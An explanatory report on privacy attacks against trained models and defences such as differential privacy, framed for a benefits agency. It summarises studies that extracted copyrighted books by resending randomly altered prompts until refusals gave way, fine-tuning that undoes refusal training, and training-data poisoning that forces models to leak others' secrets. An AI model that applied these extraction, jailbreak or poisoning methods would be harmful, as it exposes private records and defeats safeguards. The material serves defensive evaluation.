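*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack on fine-tuned models that doesn't require the attacker to train reference models. The attacker runs a text through both the fine-tuned model and the original model it was tuned from, then examines only the positions where the fine-tuned model's first choice for the next token is wrong. If the text was in the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning will usually have raised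 the probability of the correct token at these positions, even though the model still ranks another token higher. The attacker divides the sum of the increases in the correct tokens' log-probabilities by the sum of the decreases. A high ratio suggests that the model was fine-tuned on the text.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 short news passages for up to three passes. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 82.6% of the passages used in training, and its AUC was 0.993. It identified 99.0% when used against a model with 7 billion parameters. The attack did much worse when the researchers trained only an adapter, identifying 1.5% of the training passages for GPT-2 and 17.6% for the larger model.

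The share of flagged records that are members still depends on the base rate. If 1% of the candidates are members, and an attack catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others, half of the records it flags are members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack on the fully fine-tuned GPT-2 caught 33.1% of members. With the same base rate, about 77% of the records it flagged would be members.

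This method requires the probabilities of individual tokens and a copy of the model from before fine-tuning. A clerk who sees only the assistant's written answers has neither. But if the agency published its fine-tuned model, or someone stole the file, an attacker could use the method on the few thousand answers that employees wrote to train it.

### Leaks from records the model never trained on

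Some developers try to protect private records by using them only to choose which public data to train on. For example, an agency might pick the public letters that most resemble its own case files and train a model on those letters alone. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) showed that this method can still reveal which private records guided the choice.

One common method of selecting public images scores each one by its similarity to the closest private image. If a public image scores 0.93 and an attacker has a photograph whose similarity to it is exactly 0.93, that photograph was probably in the private set. A photograph with a similarity of 0.97 cannot have been in the set, because it would have raised the score. Developers sometimes publish these scores, but researchers could also infer membership from the list of selected images alone. To attack the finished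 model, they had to plant a few specially made images in the public data before the selection. Attackers could do this through expired domains, as in split-view poisoning.

Another method scores public data by its average usefulness across all the private records. This hides each record better, but small private sets still leaked. Agencies with little data of their own have the most reason to use public data this way, so they may be the most exposed.

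The tabular models that read labelled rows as examples instead of training on them have a similar weakness. The rows are inference data, but an attacker can still ask whether a person's row is among them. In *TabPATE*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of the attack on five datasets of between 748 and 5,404 rows, including credit and diabetes records. The average results were:

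| What the attacker sees | Can the attacker add rows? | AUC | Members caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted label only | No | 0.55 | 1.4% |
| Probabilities | No | 0.73 | 9.9% |
| Predicted label only | Yes | 0.81 | 29.7% |
| Probabilities | Yes | 0.96 | 75.4% |

An attacker who can add rows to the training data, which is a form of poisoning, can use them to learn whether a person's record was also included. If the attacker sees only the model's predicted labels, they add copies of the target's record with the wrong label and count how many it takes to change the model's prediction. They need more copies if the genuine row is in the training data, because it pulls the prediction back towards the right label. In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker poisons the training data and then applies LiRA to the model's confidence.

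If people can only query the model, an agency could therefore protect its records fairly well by showing them a label instead of a probability. This would give much less protection against a caseworker who can also add rows and set their labels. Differential privacy limits what any of these attackers can learn. In a test on the credit data, it reduced the LiRA attack without poisoning to little better than guessing.

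## Can personal records be recovered from a trained model?

An attacker can use membership inference only to test whether a record they already have was in the training data. Model inversion and extraction can reveal information the attacker lacks. Model inversion estimates a person's unknown attribute or a typical member of a class, while extraction recovers the actual contents of a training record.

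### Inferring a missing fact

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues introduced model inversion in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), a study of models that set the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose depends partly on a patient's genes, so the model takes genetic variants as inputs. The attacker knows a patient's basic details and dose but not their genes. To infer the genes, the attacker runs the model once for each possible variant, compares the predicted doses with the real one, and allows for how common each variant is.

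Suppose 30% of patients carry a variant. For one patient, the model predicts 25 mg a week with the variant and 40 mg without it, and real doses vary around the predictions with a standard deviation of 8 mg. The patient takes 26 mg.

with the variant: 0.3 × exp(−(26 − 25)² / (2 × 8²)) ≈ 0.298

without it: 0.7 × exp(−(26 − 40)² / (2 × 8²)) ≈ 0.151

The probability that the patient carries the variant is 0.298 / (0.298 + 0.151), or about 66%, up from 30%. If an analyst at the benefits agency knew a claim's fraud score and every answer but one, they could try each possible value for the missing answer in the same way.

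Class reconstruction dates from a 2015 study in which Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart attacked a face-recognition model that gave a confidence score for each name. They chose a name and adjusted an image step by step to raise that name's score, until a blurred but recognisable face appeared. This worked because each label stood for one person, so a typical image for that label looked like that person. The agency's fraud model has only the labels "fraud" and "no fraud", and a typical fraudulent claim does not resemble any particular person's claim.

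Critics object that much of this is ordinary statistics, which is why Shokri and colleagues did not count such inferences as leakage. The link between genes and warfarin doses holds for everyone, so withdrawing a patient's record would not protect that patient. But a model can make a harmful inference easy for anyone with access to it, no matter whose records it was trained on. The objection also assumes that the model learned only the general pattern. If the model guesses more accurately for people in the training data than for similar people outside it, the difference comes from the training records.

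Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tried to separate the two in a model that continues hospital records, which are sequences of codes for diagnoses, tests and medicines. They gave the model part of a patient's record, without any codes directly related to a sensitive condition, and generated many continuations. They flagged the patient if more than 30% of these contained the sensitive diagnosis. Given only a patient's age, the model flagged nobody. These are the results with 50 codes:

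| Sensitive diagnosis | Patients who have it | Patients flagged | Flags that are right | Share of cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 23 | 41% | 1.8% |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 162 | 58% | 8.4% |
| Mental health | 6.0% | 202 | 72% | 11.4% |

The model missed most cases, but its flags were right far more often than chance. Some of its predictions were reasonable medical inferences. For example, it predicted HIV for a patient whose record included a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is common in people with HIV. Another record showed little more than that a 48-year-old with a history of falls had visited the emergency department, yet 31% of the continuations included alcohol abuse.

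To check for memorisation, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed a patient's age and ran the model again. In the two cases they illustrate, the prediction stayed much the same at nearby ages, which suggests that the model had learned a general pattern. This evidence is indirect because age also affects the real risk. Retraining the model without the patient's record would measure that record's effect.

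### Measuring memorisation

Researchers usually show that a model has memorised text by extracting it. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test. A researcher takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 (about 38 words) as a prefix, and checks whether it reproduces the other 50 exactly.

The probability of producing the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives each correct token in a 50-token continuation a probability of 99%, it produces all 50 about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 90% per token, it does so only 0.5% of the time. A long exact match is therefore likely only when almost every correct token has a probability close to 100%.

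The standard test can miss memorised text because it usually checks only one answer, built by choosing the most likely token at each step. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) describe a model whose answer differed slightly from a passage in *The Great Gatsby*. The test therefore missed the passage, but the model would produce it exactly about one time in seven if asked repeatedly. Counting close matches as well as exact ones raised the share of Wikipedia passages that could be extracted from another model from 1.42% to 2.57%.

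A match can also overstate memorisation, because a capable model can complete predictable text that was not in its training data. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that reproduction is evidence of memorisation only if the model is much less likely to reproduce similar text from outside its training data. In their extreme example, a model is asked to repeat a passage, and its success is not evidence of memorisation because it can repeat any passage it is given.

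Researchers tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and 5,000 from the following year. The model reproduced 10-token endings for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones. About a quarter of the 7.54% could therefore be ordinary prediction, which a study that tested only training text would have counted as memorisation. For 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one later passage behind the second figure turned out to contain text from the training data.

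A model can also memorise text that an attacker could not extract in practice. Cooper and colleagues compared Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with a book he published after Meta trained its Llama 3.1 70B model. By this comparison, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker could expect to extract only 12.3% word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. The most weakly memorised passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to extract.

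The rest of the memorised text remains in the parameters, which may affect whether the law treats a model as personal data. It could also help an attacker who has the parameter file and a short list of candidates, such as possible dates of birth, because they can calculate the model's probability for each candidate without waiting for the model to produce it.

### Rare details and repeated records

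A language model can learn to predict "yours sincerely" from the pattern in millions of letters, but no general pattern predicts a claimant's phone number, so the model can learn to predict the number only by storing it. Storage is more likely when a detail is repeated in the training data, so the details most at risk are unusual ones that appear many times.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) that, on average, models produced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Deduplication removes the extra copies before training. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a popular web dataset. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised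 text about a tenth as often.

Deduplication does not rule out memorisation, because it leaves one copy of each passage and models sometimes memorise text that appeared only once. It also misses personal details that recur in different passages. If the agency sends a claimant 30 different letters, software that removes duplicate letters will keep all 30, each with the same name and address. Each further pass over the data during fine-tuning then shows the model every letter again.

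How often a name appears in the training data is also a poor guide to whether it will leak. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in how often a model fine-tuned on hospital records produced each name. Names in document headers were among the most repeated, but the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold. They suspect that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more.

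### What safeguards hide

Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages, and some also filter the output. Ahmed and colleagues tested these safeguards in August and September 2025 by trying to extract 13 books from four commercial models. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If the first answer was close enough to the book's text, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the unaltered request. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of the request until one got past the refusals. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order.

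Researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude for about $120, 76.8% from Gemini for $2.44 and 70.3% from Grok for about $8. GPT-4.1 produced 4.0% and refused to continue past the first chapter, so its figure may reflect refusals more than memorisation. As expected, extraction failed at the first step on all four models for a novel published after their training.

These figures are mostly the best single runs, with different settings for each model, so they don't rank the models by risk. Most attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and the researchers had mostly picked books that another model was known to have memorised. An agency's case letters, unlike famous novels, don't exist in many copies online, so the percentages are little guide to how much of a letter could be recovered. The results do show that a model can contain long passages that it normally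 refuses to output.

Fine-tuning can undo this protection even when no one tries to get round refusals. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They measured how much of each book the models reproduced in runs of five or more words, across 100 attempts per excerpt. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4%, with no run longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books by other authors, and the longest runs exceeded 460 words.

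The measure can overstate how much a model has memorized because it counts short runs of words. In the tests on other authors' books, 76.6% of the words counted were in runs of five to nine words, about as short as the Wikipedia endings that models often guess. Long runs are much better evidence of memorization, and GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of the children's novel *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

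The text almost certainly came from the original training, since the fine-tuning data did not include these books. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues also compared stages of training in Llama 3.1 405B. Before Meta trained the model to follow instructions, it reproduced up to 92% of a book by the same measure. That training cut the figure to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

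*Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports tests on three models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Further training on harmless factual questions made them more likely to reveal email addresses they had memorised from the published emails of Enron, a collapsed American energy company. The models never produced decoy addresses that were absent from the training data, so they were not just getting better at guessing. Their reasoning and refusals hardly changed, and the usual checks before release would not have detected the problem.

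The study covered only one source and one kind of personal data, but it gives the agency a reason to test its assistant for leaks after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning examples contain no personal data.

### Tests on hospital and personal records

Researchers at Yale fine-tuned two models with 8 billion parameters to suggest diagnoses from 10,000 inpatient records, without removing names or dates. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, then gave the models the start of each record and checked whether their output contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the original. For one of the models, the results were:

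| Length of the opening given | Matches before fine-tuning | Matches after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 100 tokens | 0.08% | 3.89% |
| 200 tokens | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 300 tokens | 4.17% | 23.82% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% |

The middle column shows roughly how much a model can predict without training on the records. But a model also learns the hospital's stock phrases during fine-tuning, which would help it continue any record from that hospital. A stricter comparison would test the fine-tuned model on records of patients who were not in its training data. The attacker also needs the first 500 tokens of a record, which already contain a good deal of information about the patient.

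Across 10,000 outputs, the same model reproduced 3,192 items that software classed as protected health information and that Li and colleagues confirmed were in the original notes. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. They also read 200 outputs that overlapped with the records and found 30 protected items that the software had missed, along with 98 other sensitive details, such as histories of drug use. An agency that relies on similar software to remove personal details before training should expect it to miss some.

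Stopping training early would not have prevented this. In the other model, memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while its diagnoses for new patients kept improving until the seventh pass. Three more passes raised memorisation from 7.5% to 11.6% and made the diagnoses worse.

Later training may not remove what a model has memorised. Li and colleagues found that a medical model reproduced 50-token passages from clinical guidelines in 8.85% of tests before fine-tuning on exam questions and 7.90% afterwards. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that fills in gaps instead of writing from left to right. Most of the personal details the model had memorised from Enron emails could still be extracted after it was trained to follow instructions.

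A Munich hospital study found much less leakage of names. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge summaries to write follow-up plans, a task in which the names appeared only in the inputs. Given the 50 tokens before a name, the smallest Llama model produced the right name once, the same as before fine-tuning. Given the first letter as well, it was right 91 times, compared with 25 before fine-tuning, but it recovered only 15 different names both before and after.

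When any name from the dataset counted as a match, the fine-tuned model produced 11,754 matches, and the original model, which had never trained on the summaries, produced 9,638. Many of these matches are presumably common German names. The Yale and Munich results contradict each other less than they seem to, because reproducing any 30-token sequence from a record is much easier than putting the right name in the right place.

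*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest challenge to earlier reports of leaked personal data. The researchers tested three models in 32 languages. Given the text before each item, the largest model recovered 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. In most successful cases, the prompt already contained much of the answer. For example, a person's name and employer often suggest their email address, and a fax number may differ from the phone number by one digit. When the researchers excluded prompts with strong clues, recovery fell almost to zero.

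The models tested had at most 13 billion parameters and were trained on general web text, so the result doesn't rule out leakage from larger models or from fine-tuning on a small set of case files. The agency could test for leakage from its own assistant by putting invented reference numbers in some of the fine-tuning examples and keeping a matching set out. If the finished model recovers more of the included numbers than the excluded ones, it has memorised some of them, and real reference numbers are at risk too.

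### Poisoning that makes other people's records leak

The tests above measure accidental memorisation, but an attacker who can add training data may be able to cause memorisation deliberately. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who wants a secret, such as a social security number, from someone else's record. The attacker has never seen the record but knows its format. They add records in the same format with false values, which train the model to treat values close to the real one as unlikely. The model can then fit the genuine record only by memorising its exact value.

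After training, the attacker queries the model with the text surrounding a secret. The attack recovered up to 86% of targeted secrets when the attacker could only add data, and up to 100% when they could also change the training process. In the data-only version, the attacker needs a substitute model of the same design to prepare the false records, and this is easier to obtain if the agency's supplier uses a published model. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another attack that uses poisoning to extract data from a fine-tuning set.

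Differential privacy stopped the model from outputting the secrets directly, but Al Mamun and colleagues could still identify them by comparing the model's loss on many candidate values, at privacy settings that left the model accurate enough to use. This second method requires an interface that reveals losses, which a staff assistant does not need to provide. The agency could also remove reference numbers and bank details from its fine-tuning examples, since neither method can recover a value that was never in the training data.

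## How far do differential privacy and other techniques protect the records?

De-identification means deleting or replacing details that identify a person, such as reference numbers and bank details. One form, data masking, replaces real values with false but realistic ones. The NSA and its partners recommend masking where possible, because a model can still learn from the overall pattern of values and a thief who takes the file gets fewer sensitive details.

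Masking works much less well against someone who has a second file to compare with the first. Suppose the benefits agency removes the names of 3 million claimants but leaves each person's date of birth, sex and postal district. With about 25,000 possible dates, two sexes and 3,000 districts, there are 150 million combinations, or 50 for every claimant. If claimants were spread evenly, about 98% of them would have a combination nobody else shared. Real populations are less even, but most people would still be unique, and anyone with a list of names, addresses and birthdays could put the names back. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, found the medical record of the governor of Massachusetts this way with a voter list that cost $20.

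The agency could keep only the year from each date of birth, which would leave about seven claimants in each combination. But the number of children, the type of benefit and the months of payment would still tell those seven apart. Each detail the agency removes also makes the data less useful for training, and the agency can't know what other files an attacker has or will have in thirty years.

### Differential privacy

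Differential privacy avoids this problem because its guarantee doesn't depend on what the attacker already knows. It applies to a procedure that includes some randomness, such as a way of training a model. Call the procedure M, and take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one person's record is in only one of them. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

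Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. In words, adding or removing one person can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.1, so the result is nearly the same with or without the person. At ε = 8 it is almost 3,000.

In the simplest case, the agency wants to publish how many people in each town are under investigation. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the agency adds random noise x to each count, with a probability proportional to exp(−ε|x|). Shifting the true count by 1 then changes the probability of any published number by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The average error is 1/ε, or 2 people at ε = 0.5. An error of 2 is trivial in a city with 5,000 investigations but is half the total in a village with 4.

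Every further release weakens the protection, because an attacker who sees many noisy versions of a number can average out the noise. In the simplest accounting, the epsilons add up, so ten counts that cover the same person, each with an epsilon of 0.5, have a total epsilon of 5.

To train a model privately, developers usually use DP-SGD, which stands for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Each update has four steps:

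1. The program picks a batch of records at random, so any one record plays no part in most updates.
2. For each record separately, it calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the parameter change that would reduce the loss on that record. It shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
3. It adds the gradients together, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the batch size to get the update.
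4. A calculation called privacy accounting works out how much epsilon the updates have used so far. Training has to stop before the total passes the agreed budget.

Shrinking the gradients limits how far one strange record can pull the model, and the noise hides what pull remains.

### What epsilon means for membership inference

The definition also limits membership inference. Let S be all the results that would lead an attacker to say "this record was in the training data". If the record was in the data, the probability of S is the attack's true positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the probability of S is the false positive rate (FPR). Putting these into the definition gives

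TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With a false positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, the limits are:

| Epsilon | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

At ε = 8 the formula gives a number far above 100%, so the figure in the table comes from applying the definition to the cases where the attacker says "not in the data", which gives TPR ≤ 1 − 0.99/e⁸. An epsilon of 8 still usefully limits an attacker who needs a much lower false positive rate. An attacker who could accept only one false alarm in 100,000 would catch at most 3% of members.

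The same factor limits how much an attacker's estimate that someone is in the data can change. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts with an estimate of 1% can reach no more than about 2.7%. The earlier example of LiRA, the attack that compares reference models, had a likelihood ratio of 20. That ratio would be impossible if the target had been trained with an ε much below 3, since e³ is about 20.

Models trained at high epsilon often resist attacks much better than the formal guarantee implies. The method Wahdany and colleagues used on the credit data weakened LiRA even at ε = 10, which in theory permits an almost perfect attack. One reason is that the guarantee covers the worst case. For DP-SGD, this is usually an attacker who knows every other record, sees every noisy update and is looking for a record with the greatest possible influence. Most real attackers see only the finished model.

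This kind of resistance is useful evidence, but only about the attacks that have been tried. The test at ε = 10, for example, did not include the stronger attackers who can add rows, and Al Mamun and colleagues still exposed secrets in privately trained models by comparing losses. An agency that publishes a model at ε = 10 can't take back the copies if a better attack appears later.

### The cost in accuracy and computation

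*VaultGemma* (Google's VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes what was then the largest language model with published parameters to be trained with differential privacy from the start. The model has 1 billion parameters, and its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with a δ of about one in 9 billion. The team trained it with DP-SGD for 100,000 updates, using about 518,000 passages of text in each batch.

Batch size matters because the noise adds up across the model's parameters. In any single direction, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.61C, while one passage could contribute at most C. That is enough noise to obscure one passage, but half a million passages pushing the same way will easily outweigh it. A model with a billion parameters has a billion directions, however, and across all of them the noise came to about 19,000C (0.61 × √10⁹). The combined contribution of a small batch would have been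 much smaller than that.

In total, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens on 2,048 of Google's chips. The common rule of 20 tokens per parameter would have required 20 billion, although developers often go well beyond that rule for small models. These are some of the results, compared with a newer Google model of the same size and with a somewhat larger OpenAI model from 2019, both trained without differential privacy:

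| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The VaultGemma Team concludes that models trained with differential privacy are about as useful as ordinary models were five years earlier. Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe than VaultGemma, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap between them.

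The team detected no memorisation when they ran the standard 50-token test on about a million training passages, even counting continuations that came within 10% of the original. Every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some passages. Such tests can miss memorised text, but a differential privacy guarantee also supports this result.

Smaller datasets make private training harder because there are fewer records to outweigh the noise. Wahdany and colleagues tested their method, TabPATE, on tables of a few thousand rows at most. It splits the private rows among several copies of a tabular model and has the copies vote on labels for invented rows. It adds noise to the votes, and the final model receives only the invented rows. On five yes-or-no tasks, where guessing would score 50%, average accuracy fell from 76.7% without privacy to 71.2% at ε = 10 and 55.6% at ε = 1.

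Private models did even worse at predicting numbers. On eight other datasets at ε = 10, the typical error rose from about 41% of the spread of the outcomes to 76%. On one set of house prices it rose from 24% to 95%, which is hardly better than predicting the average price for every house. A benefits agency with 100,000 investigated claims has more data, but these results suggest it should test a private fraud model before promising a strict epsilon.

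The loss of accuracy is also uneven. A model tends to predict unusual records badly, which gives them larger gradients, and DP-SGD shrinks the largest gradients most. A small group also has few records to offset the noise. A private model therefore often works worst for the people most exposed to membership inference. The agency would need to check its fraud model's error rate separately for claimants in unusual situations, since accuracy could fall by a point or two overall but by much more for them.

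### Judging a supplier's claim

A supplier may tell the agency that its product is "differentially private" and that nobody can be re-identified. NIST gives a nearly identical example of a claim that buyers struggle to assess, and it published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help them. The guidelines arrange the factors a buyer should consider in a pyramid and describe common mistakes as "privacy hazards".

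Epsilon means little unless the buyer knows what counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single passage of 1,024 tokens. Its training data could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted as a separate record. By the simplest accounting, someone whose details appear in seven passages has an epsilon of 14 instead of 2, a level that guarantees practically nothing. The agency would have the same problem if it fine-tuned its staff assistant on 30 letters to each claimant and counted each letter as a record. It should count all of a claimant's letters as one record, which would require more noise or a larger dataset.

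The buyer also needs to ask which data the guarantee covers. Developers often apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, and the VaultGemma Team warns that this leaves exposed anything the model memorised in its original training. When Near and colleagues presented the draft guidelines in 2023, they pointed out that differential privacy does not necessarily protect stored data. An intruder who copies the claims database gets the real claims, even if the agency trained its model on them with differential privacy.

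### The 2020 census

The best-known public use of differential privacy is the 2020 US census. The law requires the Census Bureau to keep answers confidential, but every statistic it publishes about a small area reveals something about the people there. Suppose a block has three residents whose average age is 30, whose median age is 24 and whose oldest member is 60. Their ages must add up to 90, so the youngest is 6. An attacker with enough tables can work out ages, sexes and races for many blocks, then look for matching names in other files.

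Census Bureau officials said that faster computers and wider access to voter lists and commercial data had made this easier, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). Under John Abowd, then its chief scientist, the Bureau added noise to the detailed data that states use to draw voting districts, but not to the state totals that decide how many seats each state has in Congress.

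After early tests, many users feared that the figures for small areas would be useless. Alabama sued to stop the system but later dropped the case, and states drew their districts with the noisy data. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper questioned whether the threat was real, arguing that chance alone would produce most of the matches in the Bureau's reconstruction experiment. The Bureau set a total epsilon of 19.61 for the redistricting data, which meant milder noise than critics sometimes implied but also a very weak formal limit on what an attacker could learn.

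In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using "noise infusion", which includes differential privacy, in any statistical product. The agencies may make figures coarser by rounding or grouping them, or withhold them as a last resort. The department's spokesperson said that indiscriminate noise had "ultimately undermined confidence in the department's products", but did not answer when reporters asked for examples.

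Besides differential privacy, the ban rules out synthetic data and record swapping, an older technique that exchanges some details between similar households, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). Johnson and Bowen write in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the ban takes the Bureau back towards the standards of 1980, which the Bureau had called insufficient after simulating attacks. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), from the Association of Public Data Users, predicts that the ban will lead to less privacy, less usable data, or both.

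That prediction has a good technical basis. If the county total and the other villages' figures are public, anyone can subtract to recover the figure withheld for one village. To prevent this, the Bureau has to withhold or blur other figures too, and small places lose the most. Beth Jarosz, APDU's vice president, expects that the Bureau may not be able to publish any data for some counties with a few hundred people, which could leave users who objected to noisy figures for small areas with no figures at all.

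The first effects have been delays. The Bureau postponed the 2025 figures from the American Community Survey, its large yearly survey of households, and the Census Project (2026), a coalition of over 800 organisations, blamed the order. Census State Data Centers (2026) reported that the figures came out on 29 October, the first survey data released under the new policy. The Census Bureau (2026) plans to release the survey's five-year estimates in January 2027. The published 2020 census data will not change. The Bureau expects to show a trial version of its methods for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

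It is unclear whether the ban would also cover a model trained with DP-SGD. The Bureau applies the order to any information its staff produce from confidential data. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports that the Bureau's leaders read the ban as including formally private methods. But the order defines noise infusion as adding random values to a dataset, while DP-SGD adds them to a model's updates.

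### Keeping the records apart

Differential privacy limits what people can learn from a result, but it doesn't stop whoever runs the training from seeing the records. Several other techniques aim to prevent that.

In federated learning, the records stay where they are. Suppose the agency's regional offices each hold their own claims. A central server sends the current model to every office, each office trains it on local claims and sends back an update, and the server averages the updates into the next version. Someone who breaks into the server finds no claims there. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, note that privacy is often the main reason for adopting this design, and that the design itself gives attackers a reason to breach it.

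The updates can reveal the claims. A simple model might multiply each entry on a claim by a weight and add a constant. When an office trains this model on one claim using squared loss, the gradient for each weight is the model's error times the corresponding entry, and the gradient for the constant is the error alone. If the entries are 12 and 8 and the error is −0.5, the office sends −6, −4 and −0.5. The server can divide the first two numbers by the third to recover the exact entries, 12 and 8. Averaging over many claims makes recovery much harder, and with larger models the server has to search for records that would produce the update, but the update still carries information about the records.

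Secure multi-party computation can hide the individual updates. It lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs, and the NSA guidance recommends it alongside federated learning. Suppose three offices want to add up 12, 7 and 20. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one office adds and the other subtracts:

first office: 12 + 50 + 31 = 93

second office: 7 − 50 + 8 = −35

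third office: 20 − 31 − 8 = −19

The server receives 93, −35 and −19, which look meaningless separately but add up to 39, the right total. In practice the offices draw the secret numbers from a huge range, so a masked value gives no information about the original. This prevents whoever runs the server from learning an office's original value, unless they collude with enough of the offices. Masking doesn't change the finished model, so anyone who can query it can still carry out the same attacks.

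Hardware enclaves protect records from the operator of the computer that processes them. An enclave is a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, even from the machine's administrators. Before sending any claims, the agency can get a signed hash of the program inside from the chip, which shows that the cloud company hasn't swapped the program for another. The agency then has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring side effects such as timing. An enclave also doesn't protect the records from a clerk who queries the model running inside it.

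To use synthetic data, the agency would train a generator on real claims and give contractors the artificial claims it produces. A contractor who lost the file would then expose no real claims, provided that the generator hadn't memorised any. An ordinary generator doesn't guarantee this, and claims from unusual households are the most likely to reappear almost unchanged. If the agency trains the generator with differential privacy, the privacy guarantee covers all the artificial claims, however many it produces, because further processing of a private result can't weaken the guarantee. The contractors' models can learn only the patterns that the generator learned, which may leave out a rare kind of fraud.

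### Combining privacy and poisoning defences

Differential privacy gives some protection against poisoning because it limits the influence of every record, including poisoned ones. If an attacker adds k records, the probability of any result can rise by a factor of at most about e^(kε). Suppose a model trained on clean claims would pass a certain fraudulent claim 1% of the time, and an accomplice adds 25 false records. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 12, so the claim passes at most about 12% of the time. At ε = 1 the factor is about 70 billion, so the guarantee provides no useful limit, though DP-SGD's limit on gradients may still weaken the attack in practice.

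The voting method that protects against poisoning can also provide differential privacy if the agency adds noise to the vote count. This works because one record, whether an attacker's or a claimant's, can change only one of the 101 models' votes. TabPATE takes essentially this approach. The noise makes close votes less reliable, so the agency would have to recalculate how many poisoned records a decision can withstand.

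Other techniques interfere with each other when combined. Masking updates prevents the server from reading an office's claims, but also from noticing that an office has sent a poisoned update. This matters because ordinary averaging is very vulnerable to backdoors, according to research on handwritten digits that Nguyen and colleagues review. They add that the defences in that research depend on the server having clean test data.

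Filtering can also undermine the privacy guarantee. A filter that removes unusual records identifies them by comparison with the rest of the data, so one person's record may determine whether several others stay in. That person then influences the model through those other records too, and privacy accounting that covers only the training updates will give too small an epsilon. Fixed rules, such as discarding any claim above a set score, avoid this because they apply to each record independently of the others.

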